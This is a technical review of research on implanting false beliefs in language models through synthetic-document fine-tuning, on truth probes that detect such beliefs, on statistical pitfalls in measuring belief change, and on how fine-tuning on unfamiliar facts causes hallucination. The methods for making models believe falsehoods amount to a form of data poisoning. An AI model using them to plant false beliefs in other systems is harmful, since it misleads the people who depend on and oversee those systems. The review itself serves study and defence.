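Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it examine its beliefs critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the true and false versions in at most 10% of cases. When it did switch, it usually moved toward the truth on blatantly false claims and toward the falsehood on more plausible ones. Further reasoning may therefore favour whichever version the model already finds more plausible, though these switches were rare. The researchers also suggest that current training may not reward models for questioning firmly held beliefs.

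#### Does the claim look true inside the model?

The researchers used statements about the categories of real things for the standard truth probe, such as whether a certain Colombian airline is a company. When applied to the implanted claims after either SDF or prompting, the probe classed most of the false versions as true and the true versions as false, except for the most blatant claims. Because it also classes fragile prompted claims as true, its result is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds a claim.

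Slocum and colleagues therefore built a harder test, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to save computing time. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the same model, and included in the test 20 ordinary facts they hadn't implanted. They then trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. The true implanted claims kept the probe from succeeding merely by recognising that a claim came from synthetic documents.

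This probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. A linear classifier could not distinguish the model's representations of these falsehoods from its representations of real knowledge.

Detecting a claim with a probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. When the researchers broke one probe down into interpretable features, some of the features responded to how conventional a text was. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have relied on this difference. If documents about implausible claims use such words most often, part of the link between plausibility and detection comes from wording rather than belief.

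### Predicting which claims take hold

The comparison of classes shows a trend, but it depends on people's judgement of what is plausible. In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues tested whether measurements of the model before fine-tuning could predict the outcome for each of the 24 claims.

The model first rated each claim from 1 (impossible) through 5 (false but conceivable) to 10 (true). These ratings only weakly predicted how successfully a claim could be implanted. This isn't surprising, since stated confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in the studies described earlier.

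The better predictor came from questions with two options, one true and one false. For each question, the original model's probabilities for the two options were rescaled to add up to one. The predictor is the logarithm of the false option's rescaled probability, averaged over the questions. A rescaled probability of 0.1 gives ln(0.1) = −2.3, and 0.001 gives −6.9. For improbable claims, this is almost the same as the log-odds of the false answer against the true one, which are −2.2 and −6.9 in these cases.

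To relate this score to the outcome they used a fractional logit model. The outcome for each claim is a rate, such as the share of open answers that agree with the falsehood, and so lies between 0 and 1. A straight line could predict rates outside that range, but an S-shaped curve can't:

predicted rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here x is the predictor, a sets the position of the curve and b sets its steepness. Logistic regression uses the same curve for yes-or-no outcomes, whereas fractional logit accepts any value from 0 to 1. The usual way to fit it is to choose the parameters that make this sum as large as possible:

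Σ [ y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ) ]

Here y is the observed rate for a claim, ŷ is the predicted rate, and the sum runs over all the claims. If 70% of a model's answers agree with a claim, that claim's term is largest when the prediction is also 70%. Slocum and colleagues say their version has a single parameter, so they presumably fixed either a or b in advance.

On most measures of belief, the prediction accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims (r² of nearly 0.6). That is a strong relationship for such a simple measurement, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

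The estimate is also imprecise. Treated as an ordinary correlation across 24 independent pairs, the result has a 95% confidence interval for r² of about 0.3 to 0.8. The relationship is therefore very unlikely to be pure chance, but it could be anywhere from modest to very strong.

One of the outcomes used the same two-option questions as the predictor, so some of the agreement between the two may come from quirks in the questions' wording that affected the model both before and after training. The open questions and practical tasks were worded differently, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

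### How much training it takes

Plausibility also affects how many documents it takes to implant a claim. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 synthetic documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. By 10,000 documents, the models strongly favoured the subtle and pre-cutoff claims on open and two-option questions. Belief in the blatant claims kept growing up to 40,000 documents, as did scores on the test that compares full descriptions.

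This broadly agrees with the simple model of gradient descent in the previous section, in which a less probable answer takes longer to overtake the old one but eventually does. If that model were complete, an experimenter could implant any claim by training long enough, and plausibility would affect only how long it took.

One experiment kept the number of training steps fixed but used fewer distinct documents, so that the model read each one several times. A large cut in the number of distinct documents weakened the model's belief in the blatantly false claims but not in the plausible ones. With 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000, agreement with the claim about "ignore" comments fell from 80% to 50% on open questions. The simple model can't account for this difference between plausible and blatant claims because its equations have no term for the variety of documents.

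Warnings in the documents also had an uneven effect. The researchers began every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false parts. When asked directly, the model easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy. Yet training on them implanted the plausible claims about as well as training on documents without the notice, and only the blatantly false claims were implanted less well. An ideal Bayesian reasoner who trusted the notice would have given the documents no weight, however plausible the claim was.

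Adapter size also matters. After one pass through the documents, a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, implanted beliefs much less well than the usual rank-64 adapter, but it did well after ten passes.

### Evidence from other users of the method

Later reports support the method more than they test the prediction. The forum critic whose honey experiment appeared earlier also fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the claim that honey spoils quickly, using three passes over 10,000 documents. The scores roughly matched those Wang and colleagues reported for blatant falsehoods. This is a useful independent check on the method, but a single claim can't show how success varies with plausibility.

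*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, notes from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes good results in 2026 with about 9,600 longer documents totalling 20.5 million tokens, almost the same number as in the standard set of Slocum and colleagues. With that total held fixed, three passes over fewer documents often worked best.

The Apollo researchers also found that their models often recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but did not use it in later tasks, a problem that scores on direct questions would miss. To make the models use the facts, they dropped the tag, sometimes left out the web pages, and wrote documents closer to the situations in the tests. For a test about rewriting code, for instance, a document about that kind of code worked better than one about regulation in general. So a claim's effect on behaviour depends on both its plausibility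 and how well the training documents match the task.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether SDF worked is essentially the same problem as determining what an ordinary model believes. It also suggests that whether a belief holds up across contexts depends mostly on what the belief is about, and less on whether it came from SDF or the original training. This suggestion is consistent with the difference between blatant and plausible claims, but it is a judgement, not a measurement.

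More capable models have not so far been harder to deceive this way. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed them at least as strongly as the smaller ones. GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried, was among the most susceptible, although they had to train it on synthetic conversations because OpenAI's service didn't accept plain documents. They tested only blatant, subtle and pre-cutoff claims, and did not check whether the prior predicted success equally well in every model.

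### Plausibility is not the same as uncertainty

The predictor that worked measures how plausible the false claim is, and a model can be equally uncertain about two claims that differ greatly in plausibility. Suppose a model gives one false claim a probability of 0.1 against its true alternative, and gives another 0.9. The entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases. The predictor that Slocum and colleagues used would score the first claim −2.3 and the second −0.1, which implies that the second should be much easier to implant.

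This happens in practice with the after-cutoff claims, whose false versions the original model often preferred before training. Some of these claims could therefore score highly after training even if training changed little. The results measure the final level of belief. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* asks how much a prior makes a belief resist change, which is a question about the shift in belief. A study that measured the shift could rank the same claims differently.

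The classes differ in more than plausibility. Most of the news claims concern single events, while several of the blatant ones contradict principles that underlie much other knowledge. The cube law of gravity, for example, might be hard to implant because the model assigns it a low probability, or because it conflicts with the related physics the model has learned. Either explanation would produce the observed trend.

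Human judgements of plausibility can also be debatable. Wang and colleagues put the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024 in their blatant class, along with the claim about arithmetic. The discovery never happened, but it would barely change what people believe about the solar system. Predicting from log-probabilities avoids this problem because it uses each claim's own log-probability instead of its class, but it still depends on which 24 claims the researchers chose.

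The after-cutoff claims are the hardest to interpret. The model had no stored answer to overwrite, and it often assigned the false version a high probability too. Fine-tuning may have implanted these claims easily because the model lacked knowledge of the subject, because the claims were plausible, or both. Separating these explanations would require comparing plausible with implausible falsehoods about subjects the model has learned equally well, and comparing equally plausible falsehoods about subjects it has learned well and poorly. Slocum and colleagues did not choose their claims to allow these comparisons.

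## Why do some experiments find that confident beliefs move most?

Two studies report that the beliefs a model confidently holds or rejects are the easiest to change. We would expect the opposite if plausible claims are the easiest to implant. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* concludes that beliefs with probabilities near 0 or 1 shift more than those near 0.5. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, conclude that common, concrete facts change more than specialised ones.

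Much of the disagreement comes from comparing how far beliefs shift in some results with where they end up in others. Churina and colleagues' per-question results also give little support to their interpretation.

### Statements related to the false claim

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes training Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on three false claims from Wang and colleagues' blatant class. Two were the dwarf planet and location-dependent arithmetic claims described earlier, and the third was wrong baking instructions, such as putting frozen butter in cake batter. Each model trained on one claim, in a single pass through 40,000 to 80,000 synthetic documents.

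The experimenter measured belief with a probe. To build it, they recorded activity in the model's middle layer while it read true and false statements about Spanish words, such as "The word 'y' means 'and'". They then subtracted the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones, which gives a direction w. The score of a new statement with activity a is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a))

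A score near 1 means the activity resembles the activity that true statements produce. On the larger model, the probe was correct for about 93.5% of test statements about cities and the sizes of numbers.

For each false claim, the experimenter collected 20 statements that the claim would make more likely, 20 negations of them, and 20 unrelated statements as controls. For example, the discovery of a new dwarf planet would make it more likely that schools updated their science curricula in 2025. One control was that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. Testing two models on three claims, with 60 statements per claim, gave 360 measurements.

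Among statements that the false claim supports, those with low priors rose most, and the rank correlation between prior and shift averaged −0.67. Among the negations, those with high priors fell most, with an average correlation of −0.39. The controls showed no systematic trend.

None of these statements was the claim in the training documents. The correlations therefore describe how training on a false claim affects related beliefs, and don't show whether confidence makes a belief harder to change through direct training.

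They also don't show that extreme beliefs move more than moderate ones. Suppose training raises one statement from 0.05 to 0.35 and another from 0.50 to 0.65, and leaves a third at 0.95. The rank correlation between prior and shift is −1, yet one of the two extreme statements didn't move. Testing whether extreme beliefs move more requires comparing the sizes of the shifts, regardless of direction.

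### The trained claims on different scales

The study also reports scores for the trained claims. The table adds two calculations for each claim, its shift in log-odds and its rise as a share of the largest possible rise. A claim that starts at 0.27 can rise by at most 0.73, so a rise of 0.53 is 73% of the maximum.

| Model and claim | Documents | Prior | Final level | Shift | Shift in log-odds | Share of room used |
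|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, baking | 40,000 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 2.4 | 73% |
| 3B, arithmetic | 80,000 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 1.3 | 66% |
| 3B, dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 83% |
| 8B, baking | 40,000 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 2.2 | 42% |
| 8B, arithmetic | 80,000 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 8B, dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 60% |

In the 3B model, claims with a higher prior end at a higher level after fine-tuning but shift less, so the two measures give opposite rankings.

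The shift is the final level minus the prior, so the slope of the shift against the prior is always one less than the slope of the final level against the prior. Whenever the slope for the final level is between zero and one, the final level rises with the prior while the shift falls. In the 3B model the slopes are 0.28 for the final level and −0.72 for the shift, and in the 8B model they are 0.57 and −0.43. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* makes the equivalent point that plotting patients' improvement or their final score against their initial score shows the same relationship in two ways.

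The 8B model's results are less orderly. Its arithmetic and dwarf planet claims both ended at 0.94, and the claim with the middle prior shifted most.

Measuring the shifts in log-odds doesn't settle the matter, because the arithmetic claim then moved least in the 3B model and most in the 8B model. The 3B model's figure for the dwarf planet claim is also unreliable because the published numbers were rounded, and the true shift could be as low as 1.2 or far higher than 1.8.

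The models also trained on more documents for some claims than for others. The baking claim had the largest shift in log-odds per document in both models, but this comparison assumes that every document adds the same amount, which is doubtful if learning slows as a model comes to believe a claim.

The priors themselves look odd. Before any training, the probe gave a score of 0.68 to the 3B model's belief that arithmetic depends on location. The probe was probably responding to something other than truth, though the model may have been confused about arithmetic. If the probe wasn't tracking truth, a high prior in this study need not mean that the model found a claim plausible.

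### Ceilings

Some of the negative relationship comes from the limits of the scale. In the 3B model, the dwarf planet claim started at 0.94 and could rise by at most 0.06, while the baking claim could rise by up to 0.73. Even if training had pushed both equally hard, the baking claim would have shifted more.

The same limits explain much of the pattern in the related statements. Training on a false claim tends to raise the probability the model gives to statements the claim supports and lower the probability it gives to their negations. Supported statements that start near 1 have little room to rise, and negations that start near 0 have little room to fall. Both effects produce a negative correlation between prior and shift. As expected, the controls showed no such trend, because training doesn't push them in a consistent direction.

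Ceilings can't explain every result, though, because they only limit upward movement. In the 8B model, average belief in the statements supported by the baking and dwarf planet claims fell slightly, by 0.02 and 0.06 respectively.

### A correlation that appears in random numbers

A starting value tends to correlate negatively with the change from it, even in random data. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, demonstrate this with 50 pairs of unrelated random numbers, treated as scores before and after a brain-stimulation experiment. The before and after scores correlated at −0.04, but the before score and the change correlated at −0.67, which happens to match the average in the forum study.

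Statisticians call this mathematical coupling. If x is the score before training and y the score after, the change is y − x, so x appears on both sides of the comparison, once with a minus sign. Suppose x and y have the same variance s² and a correlation of r. Then

covariance of x and (y − x) = rs² − s² = −(1 − r)s²

variance of (y − x) = 2(1 − r)s²

correlation of x and (y − x) = −√((1 − r)/2)

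Coupling alone produces a correlation between prior and shift of −0.71 when the scores before and after training are unrelated, −0.50 when the correlation between them (r) is 0.5, and −0.16 when r is 0.95. Zero is therefore the wrong benchmark for an observed correlation. The forum study doesn't report r, so the right benchmark for its −0.67 is unknown. Coupling could account for most of that −0.67 if r was around 0.5, but for all of it only if r was about 0.1, which would mean that the scores after training were almost unrelated to the scores before.

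Coupling should affect the controls too, so they provide some evidence that it isn't the whole explanation. But they are an imperfect test, because coupling is weak when scores barely change, and the controls' scores in the 8B model stayed fairly stable.

Medical researchers have made serious mistakes of this kind. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes trials in which patients with the highest blood pressure seemed to benefit most from medication, but the relationship disappeared under more suitable analysis.

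Regression to the mean is a related problem. A patient with an unusually high reading may have high blood pressure, but the reading may also be high by chance, and the next one will then probably be lower. If k is the share of the variation in starting scores that comes from measurement error, then

observed slope of change on starting score = true slope × (1 − k) − k

With no true relationship and k = 0.4, a researcher would observe a slope of −0.4.

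Unlike a blood pressure cuff, a probe gives the same score every time the same model reads the same sentence. Its errors come from wording. A sentence might score highly because it contains a word that the probe associates with truth. If fine-tuning weakened that association, the score would fall even though the belief hadn't changed. Only quirks that training alters cause this problem, because the rest cancel out when one subtracts the old score from the new one.

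The forum study also plots shifts for statements grouped by prior, but grouping doesn't help. When Lega and colleagues split random data into halves by score, the low-scoring half improved and the high-scoring half declined, both by a statistically significant amount. They advise against both the simple correlation and the split into groups.

### When true and false become harder to tell apart

Extreme scores can also move toward the middle because training damages whatever the probe measures. The forum study tested this with 40 simple true and false statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China and that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The table shows the average score of the true statements minus that of the false ones.

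| Training text | Gap in 3B model | Gap in 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| False baking instructions | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| False arithmetic | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking conversations | not tested | 0.88 |
| Conversations with a helpful assistant | not tested | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | not tested | 0.75 |

Training on each of the three false claims narrowed the gap in both models, and fitting a new probe after training did not remove the effect. Training on either of the two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap intact. The post concludes that exposure to false facts in particular makes truth harder to separate from falsehood.

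The mathematics problems complicate this conclusion because they narrowed the gap by 0.13, more than the false baking instructions (0.10) and close to the average for the three false claims (0.15). The post attributes this to the change of subject matter, but synthetic documents about location-dependent arithmetic also differ greatly from ordinary text. The amount of training may matter too, since the gap in the 8B model narrowed more with each increase in the number of false documents. A better control would be an equal number of synthetic documents that give correct baking instructions.

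Churina and colleagues ran a control of this kind, but for a different outcome. They trained a 3B model on text without the false answers and measured its performance on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Its score had fallen by 0.15 to 0.17 by the later checkpoints, while models trained on various shares of false text had average falls of 0.12 to 0.16. Churina and colleagues describe the damage from clean text as much milder, but these figures suggest that long training on a narrow set of facts caused most of the damage.

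The damage in the forum study also affected true and false statements differently. In the 8B model, the average score of the true statements fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.70, while the false ones stayed near zero. In the 3B model, the false statements rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18, while the true ones barely moved. Either change would move some confident beliefs toward the middle without the model learning anything about those beliefs specifically. But if the damage were completely general, the sloth statement and the other controls should also have moved toward the middle, and the study found no such trend.

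### Do common facts flip more easily?

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* is mostly about claims the models had no reason to know. Churina and colleagues instead tried to overwrite familiar facts, such as Paris being the capital of France and 7 being the square root of 49. They paired each of 52 facts with a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille or 8, and rewrote the true and false versions as news reports, encyclopedia entries, social media posts and other kinds of text. They then continued pre-training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on these texts. The false versions made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the texts.

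When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer to 5 to 9% of questions. This rose to 27 to 33% when half the text was false, and to over 55% when at least 90% was, peaking at about 64% in the largest model. (The paper's abstract gives over 55% for false shares of 50% and up, which doesn't match these results.) The share of answers that fitted neither version mostly stayed between 25 and 35%, so the false answers mainly replaced correct ones.

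The models' log-odds broadly followed the training mix. A model that reproduced the mix would have log-odds for the true answer of 2.2 with 10% false text, zero with 50%, and −2.2 with 90%. In the 3B model, the average log-odds for the first token of the answer ended at about +3 to +4 with 10% false text, −1.5 with 50%, and −4.5 with 90%, and at −7.3 with only false text. If training pulls every fact toward roughly the same level in this way, the firmest beliefs move the most, as in the simple model of gradient descent.

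Churina and colleagues also found that many answers flipped abruptly after long stable periods. The flips look abrupt partly because a fact counts as flipped when its log-odds cross zero, so even a steady decline looks like a sudden change of answer. But the log-odds also fell quickly. In the 3B model trained only on false text, the average fell from 0.5 after 100 steps to −4.8 after 1,161, and then more slowly to −7.3 after 11,610. About two-thirds of the fall took place in the first tenth of training.

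#### Checking the claim about common facts

According to Churina and colleagues, concrete facts that appear often in text moved more than specialised facts or those tied to a particular time. They support this with a table that lists the "best" and "worst" questions in nine training runs only by number. Two of the numbers can be matched to questions elsewhere in the paper. The question about the fastest animal (the cheetah) is among the "best" in all nine runs, and the question about what hockey players hit (a puck) is among the "worst" in seven.

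The table's caption describes it as a measure of reliability, which suggests that the "best" questions were those the model kept getting right. If so, the cheetah fact, which is common and concrete, was one of the most resistant. But an earlier draft lists the cheetah question among the easiest to flip, which suggests that "best" means most easily flipped. In that case, the puck fact, which is just as common and concrete, was one of the most resistant. On either reading, one of the two facts contradicts the conclusion.

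The draft's other examples don't help. It classes the golf term for one stroke under par (birdie) as a common fact, but the name for a doctor who operates on patients (surgeon) as specialised knowledge. Most people would probably class them the other way round.

The ranking also appears to use log-odds after training rather than the change in log-odds. Churina and colleagues treat more negative log-odds as a larger shift, but a fact can end with very negative log-odds because it moved a long way or because it started low. Telling these apart requires each question's log-odds before training, which the paper doesn't list. The paper also doesn't measure how often each fact appears in the models' original training data. Its conclusion that common facts move most is therefore an interesting guess.

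The coupling problem directly affects another of the paper's findings. Churina and colleagues tried to repair poisoned models by copying internal activity from a clean model into one layer at a time. In the 0.5B model, the log-odds before repair correlated at −0.58 with the largest improvement. They interpret this as a sign that repair works less well on strong preferences. But the improvement is the repaired score minus the unrepaired score, so some negative correlation was inevitable.

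#### How long new facts last

Like *Layer of Truth*, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) suggests that contradicting common knowledge can help a false fact. Researchers inserted invented facts into a model's training data, then continued training the model on other text. Facts that conflicted with common knowledge lasted for tens of thousands of training steps, longer than facts that were consistent with it or completely random.

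This measures how long a new fact survives, not how easily it replaces an old one. Contradicting what the model knows could make a claim slow to implant but also distinctive enough to last.

### Analyses that avoid these problems

No statistical method removes all of these biases when each belief is measured only once before training and once after. The simplest improvement would be to measure each prior twice, with differently worded questions, and use one set of wordings to rank the beliefs and the other to calculate the shifts. A quirk in one question would then no longer affect both the ranking and the shift. Chiolero and colleagues warn that errors in the extra measurement will make a real relationship look weaker than it is, but this is safer than reporting a relationship that doesn't exist.

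Several wordings also make it possible to estimate k, the share of variation due to error, and use it to correct the slope. Chiolero and colleagues tested this correction on simulated data about children's weight, with a true correlation of 0.6 between starting value and growth. The uncorrected correlation was always too low, but the corrected one was 0.6 on average when they knew the amount of error accurately.

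Oldham's method instead correlates the change with the average of the scores before and after, rather than with the starting score. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* explains that this correlation is zero whenever the scores are equally spread out before and after, which removes the coupling in the random-number example. The result still depends on the choice of scale. In the forum study's 3B model, the standard deviation of the three trained claims shrank from 0.34 to 0.10 in probability, but only from 1.9 to 1.7 in log-odds. Oldham's method would show a strong effect of the prior in probability and almost none in log-odds. Three claims are far too few to test either result, but they show how much a ceiling can contribute.

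Researchers can save dozens of copies of a language model during training and measure every belief in each one, an option medical researchers rarely have. A statistical model can then estimate each belief's starting point and rate of change together. In simulations by Chiolero and colleagues, this approach also recovered the true correlation between starting point and change.

The experimenter should also give each claim the same number of documents and train a matching control model on true documents about the same subjects. Subtracting the control model's shifts would remove general damage to the probe and other effects of the training format.

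### Final levels have a bias of their own

Final levels tend to correlate positively with priors, because the final level includes the prior. Suppose the priors of a set of claims have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, and training adds a random amount to each with a standard deviation of 1.63. The amounts have nothing to do with the priors, so plausible claims move no further than implausible ones. The prior will still account for 60% of the variation in final levels:

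r² = 2² / (2² + 1.63²) = 0.60

Slocum and colleagues found a relationship of about that strength across their 24 claims. Their outcomes were mostly shares of answers, not log-odds, so the calculation doesn't carry over exactly. But it shows that their result is compatible with training that pushes every claim equally hard on average, in which case the plausible claims would end up more strongly believed because they started that way.

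This doesn't make the prior less useful for predicting which claims a model will assert after training, but it matters for inferring that plausible claims respond more to training. That inference requires final log-odds to rise by more than one unit for each unit of prior log-odds. A slope of exactly one means equal shifts on average, and a slope below one means the implausible claims moved further.

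The same caution applies to the after-cutoff claims that Slocum and colleagues' harder probe failed to identify as false, because a probe would probably have missed them before fine-tuning too.

How far a model appears to have adopted a belief after fine-tuning also depends on the measure. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Afterwards the model gave wrong answers to new questions when it answered in its own words, but when it had to choose from a list, its probabilities still favoured the true answer. A truth probe was less able to distinguish the wrong answers from the truth than before training.

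In a second experiment, they implanted false versions of twelve facts one at a time, such as that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union. They had a model write two sets of training answers for each fact. For the first set, they told it that the claim was false but to rely on it anyway. For the second, they gave it a coherent description of a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the trained model saw only questions and answers.

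Both training sets taught the model to state the falsehood. But according to the probe, most models trained on the coherent set came to favour the falsehood internally, while those trained on the other set generally kept more of their belief in the truth. The fact and its prior were the same in each pair, so the difference in final belief must have come from the training text. A prior therefore can't fully predict the outcome unless we also know how the new claim is presented.

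Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found that models that kept more belief in the truth after fine-tuning gave more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one question set. This measure is the final level of belief, not the change in it, so it may partly reflect how firmly the model held each fact to begin with. They kept only the 12 of their 20 initial facts that the original model clearly represented as true, so there are no weakly held facts for comparison.

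## What happens when fine-tuning teaches a model facts it does not know?

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the common suspicion that training a model to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to make things up. The model tested learned unfamiliar facts slowly, and once it had learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it used to know.

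Researchers use "hallucination" to mean fluent but false output. In most of the studies below, it means only a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer correctly before fine-tuning.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2-S questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset drawn from Wikidata, using ten different prompts for each question. Each prompt began with four randomly chosen example questions of the same kind, with their answers. For every prompt, they recorded the greedy answer, which the model builds by taking the most probable token at each step, and 16 randomly sampled answers. They used the 170 answers to each question to sort the fact into one of four classes.

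| Class | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
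| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

A fact can be HighlyKnown even if the model is not nearly certain of it. Canberra, which had a probability of 0.60 in the earlier example, would qualify if it remained more probable than Sydney under all ten prompts. For a WeaklyKnown fact, some wrong answer is usually more probable than the true one, so the log-odds of the true answer against the most probable wrong answer are negative.

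Gekhman and colleagues used only real facts, because invented ones can blur the distinction between teaching a model something it doesn't know and replacing something it does. For example, training a model to answer "Honolulu" when asked where Barack Obama was born fills a gap if it doesn't know the answer, while training it to answer "London" when it does know replaces a fact. Fine-tuning can also make a model get other facts wrong, even though they appear nowhere in the fine-tuning data. The experiments in this section mostly teach models facts they don't know and then count how many other facts they lose, so they don't directly measure how easily a false answer replaces a true one.

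Even when a model does not know a fact, it still assigns probability to competing answers. When asked where Benedict is, PaLM 2-S answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas, and training had to make Hubbard County more likely than any of them.

### Slow to learn, costly once learned

Each training set had 6,142 questions, but the share of Unknown facts varied between sets. Fine-tuning ran for 50 passes through each set. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model had to rely on what it already knew.

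The model learned facts from the three Known classes quickly and Unknown facts slowly. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the training examples, and the Unknown ones had lowered test accuracy considerably.

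A regression summarises the pattern:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the fractions of the whole training set that are Known and Unknown examples the model has learned. For a set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% accuracy when the model has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned both. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on seven kinds of question that never appeared in training, so learning where places are could make the model less accurate on questions about who founded a company.

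The model did best after training only on MaybeKnown facts. Its peak accuracy was 43.6%, compared with 40.5% after training only on HighlyKnown facts. Almost all the benefit came on MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. Training on MaybeKnown examples probably teaches the model to produce answers that it has stored but recalls unreliably.

Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the main result in newer models in 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable, so the loss came from learning new facts. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern with slightly smaller losses.

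### Where the wrong answers come from

When a model can't connect a question with its answer, it can still reduce its training loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuned models guess blindly in this way whenever a question is unfamiliar. The loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the unfamiliar training examples.

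Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In the first model's training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both models favoured the right answer on new questions that were familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's guesses approached an even spread over the four options, while the second's approached an even split between B and C.

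The same idea suggests a remedy, which is to label unfamiliar questions "I don't know" during fine-tuning. When Kang and colleagues did this with trivia questions, the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar questions in the test. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model gave the reply about equally often whether or not it knew the answer.

Rewards can also determine how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. In a multiple-choice experiment with reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also lost 3 points, but declined when there was no penalty for doing so.

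Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling Unknown facts with the answer "I don't know". When half the training set was Unknown, accuracy without relabelling fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. With relabelling, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered at both points. However, it answered fewer than 60% of all questions, so at the peak it answered only about 36% of all questions correctly. Relabelling made the model's answers more reliable, but it also stopped the model from answering some questions it would have got right.

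### When the model ignores the name

Kang and colleagues explain what a model does when it doesn't know a fact, but not why it would lose facts it knows. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that training on little-known facts teaches a model to ignore the subject's name. If the name does little to help the model predict a person's occupation, the model can reduce its loss by relying on the word "occupation" and answering "actor". It may then do the same for people whose occupations it has stored.

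They work this out for a network with a single attention layer, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. The salience S of a fact is how strongly the subject's name alone points to the right answer, and it grows with the number of times the fact appears in pre-training. The network gives a wrong answer when

attention to the name ≤ d / S

where d is a constant. A fact with twice the salience survives until attention to the name is half as large. Training on facts of low salience reduces this attention for every subject in questions of the same kind, so other weakly stored facts should be the first to disappear from the output. The stored associations don't change, which means that the facts are hidden rather than erased.

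To test this, Ghosal and colleagues trained Llama 7B on two sets of questions, one about well-known subjects such as Chrysler and the other about obscure ones. Both sets asked the same questions about countries, sports and occupations, and every answer was the USA, soccer or actor. On test questions with other answers, the model trained on well-known subjects was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 37.4% for the model trained on obscure ones. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of test subjects, and the gap grew as the test included less popular subjects. The model trained on obscure subjects also attended less to names.

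Both fine-tuned models scored above the original model's 20.1%, so even the obscure examples helped the model answer questions in this format. The advice to train on popular facts may be consistent with the finding of Gekhman and colleagues that MaybeKnown examples work best. The more popular half of a set of questions probably contains many MaybeKnown facts, since only about a quarter of the questions in EntityQuestions were HighlyKnown to PaLM 2-S.

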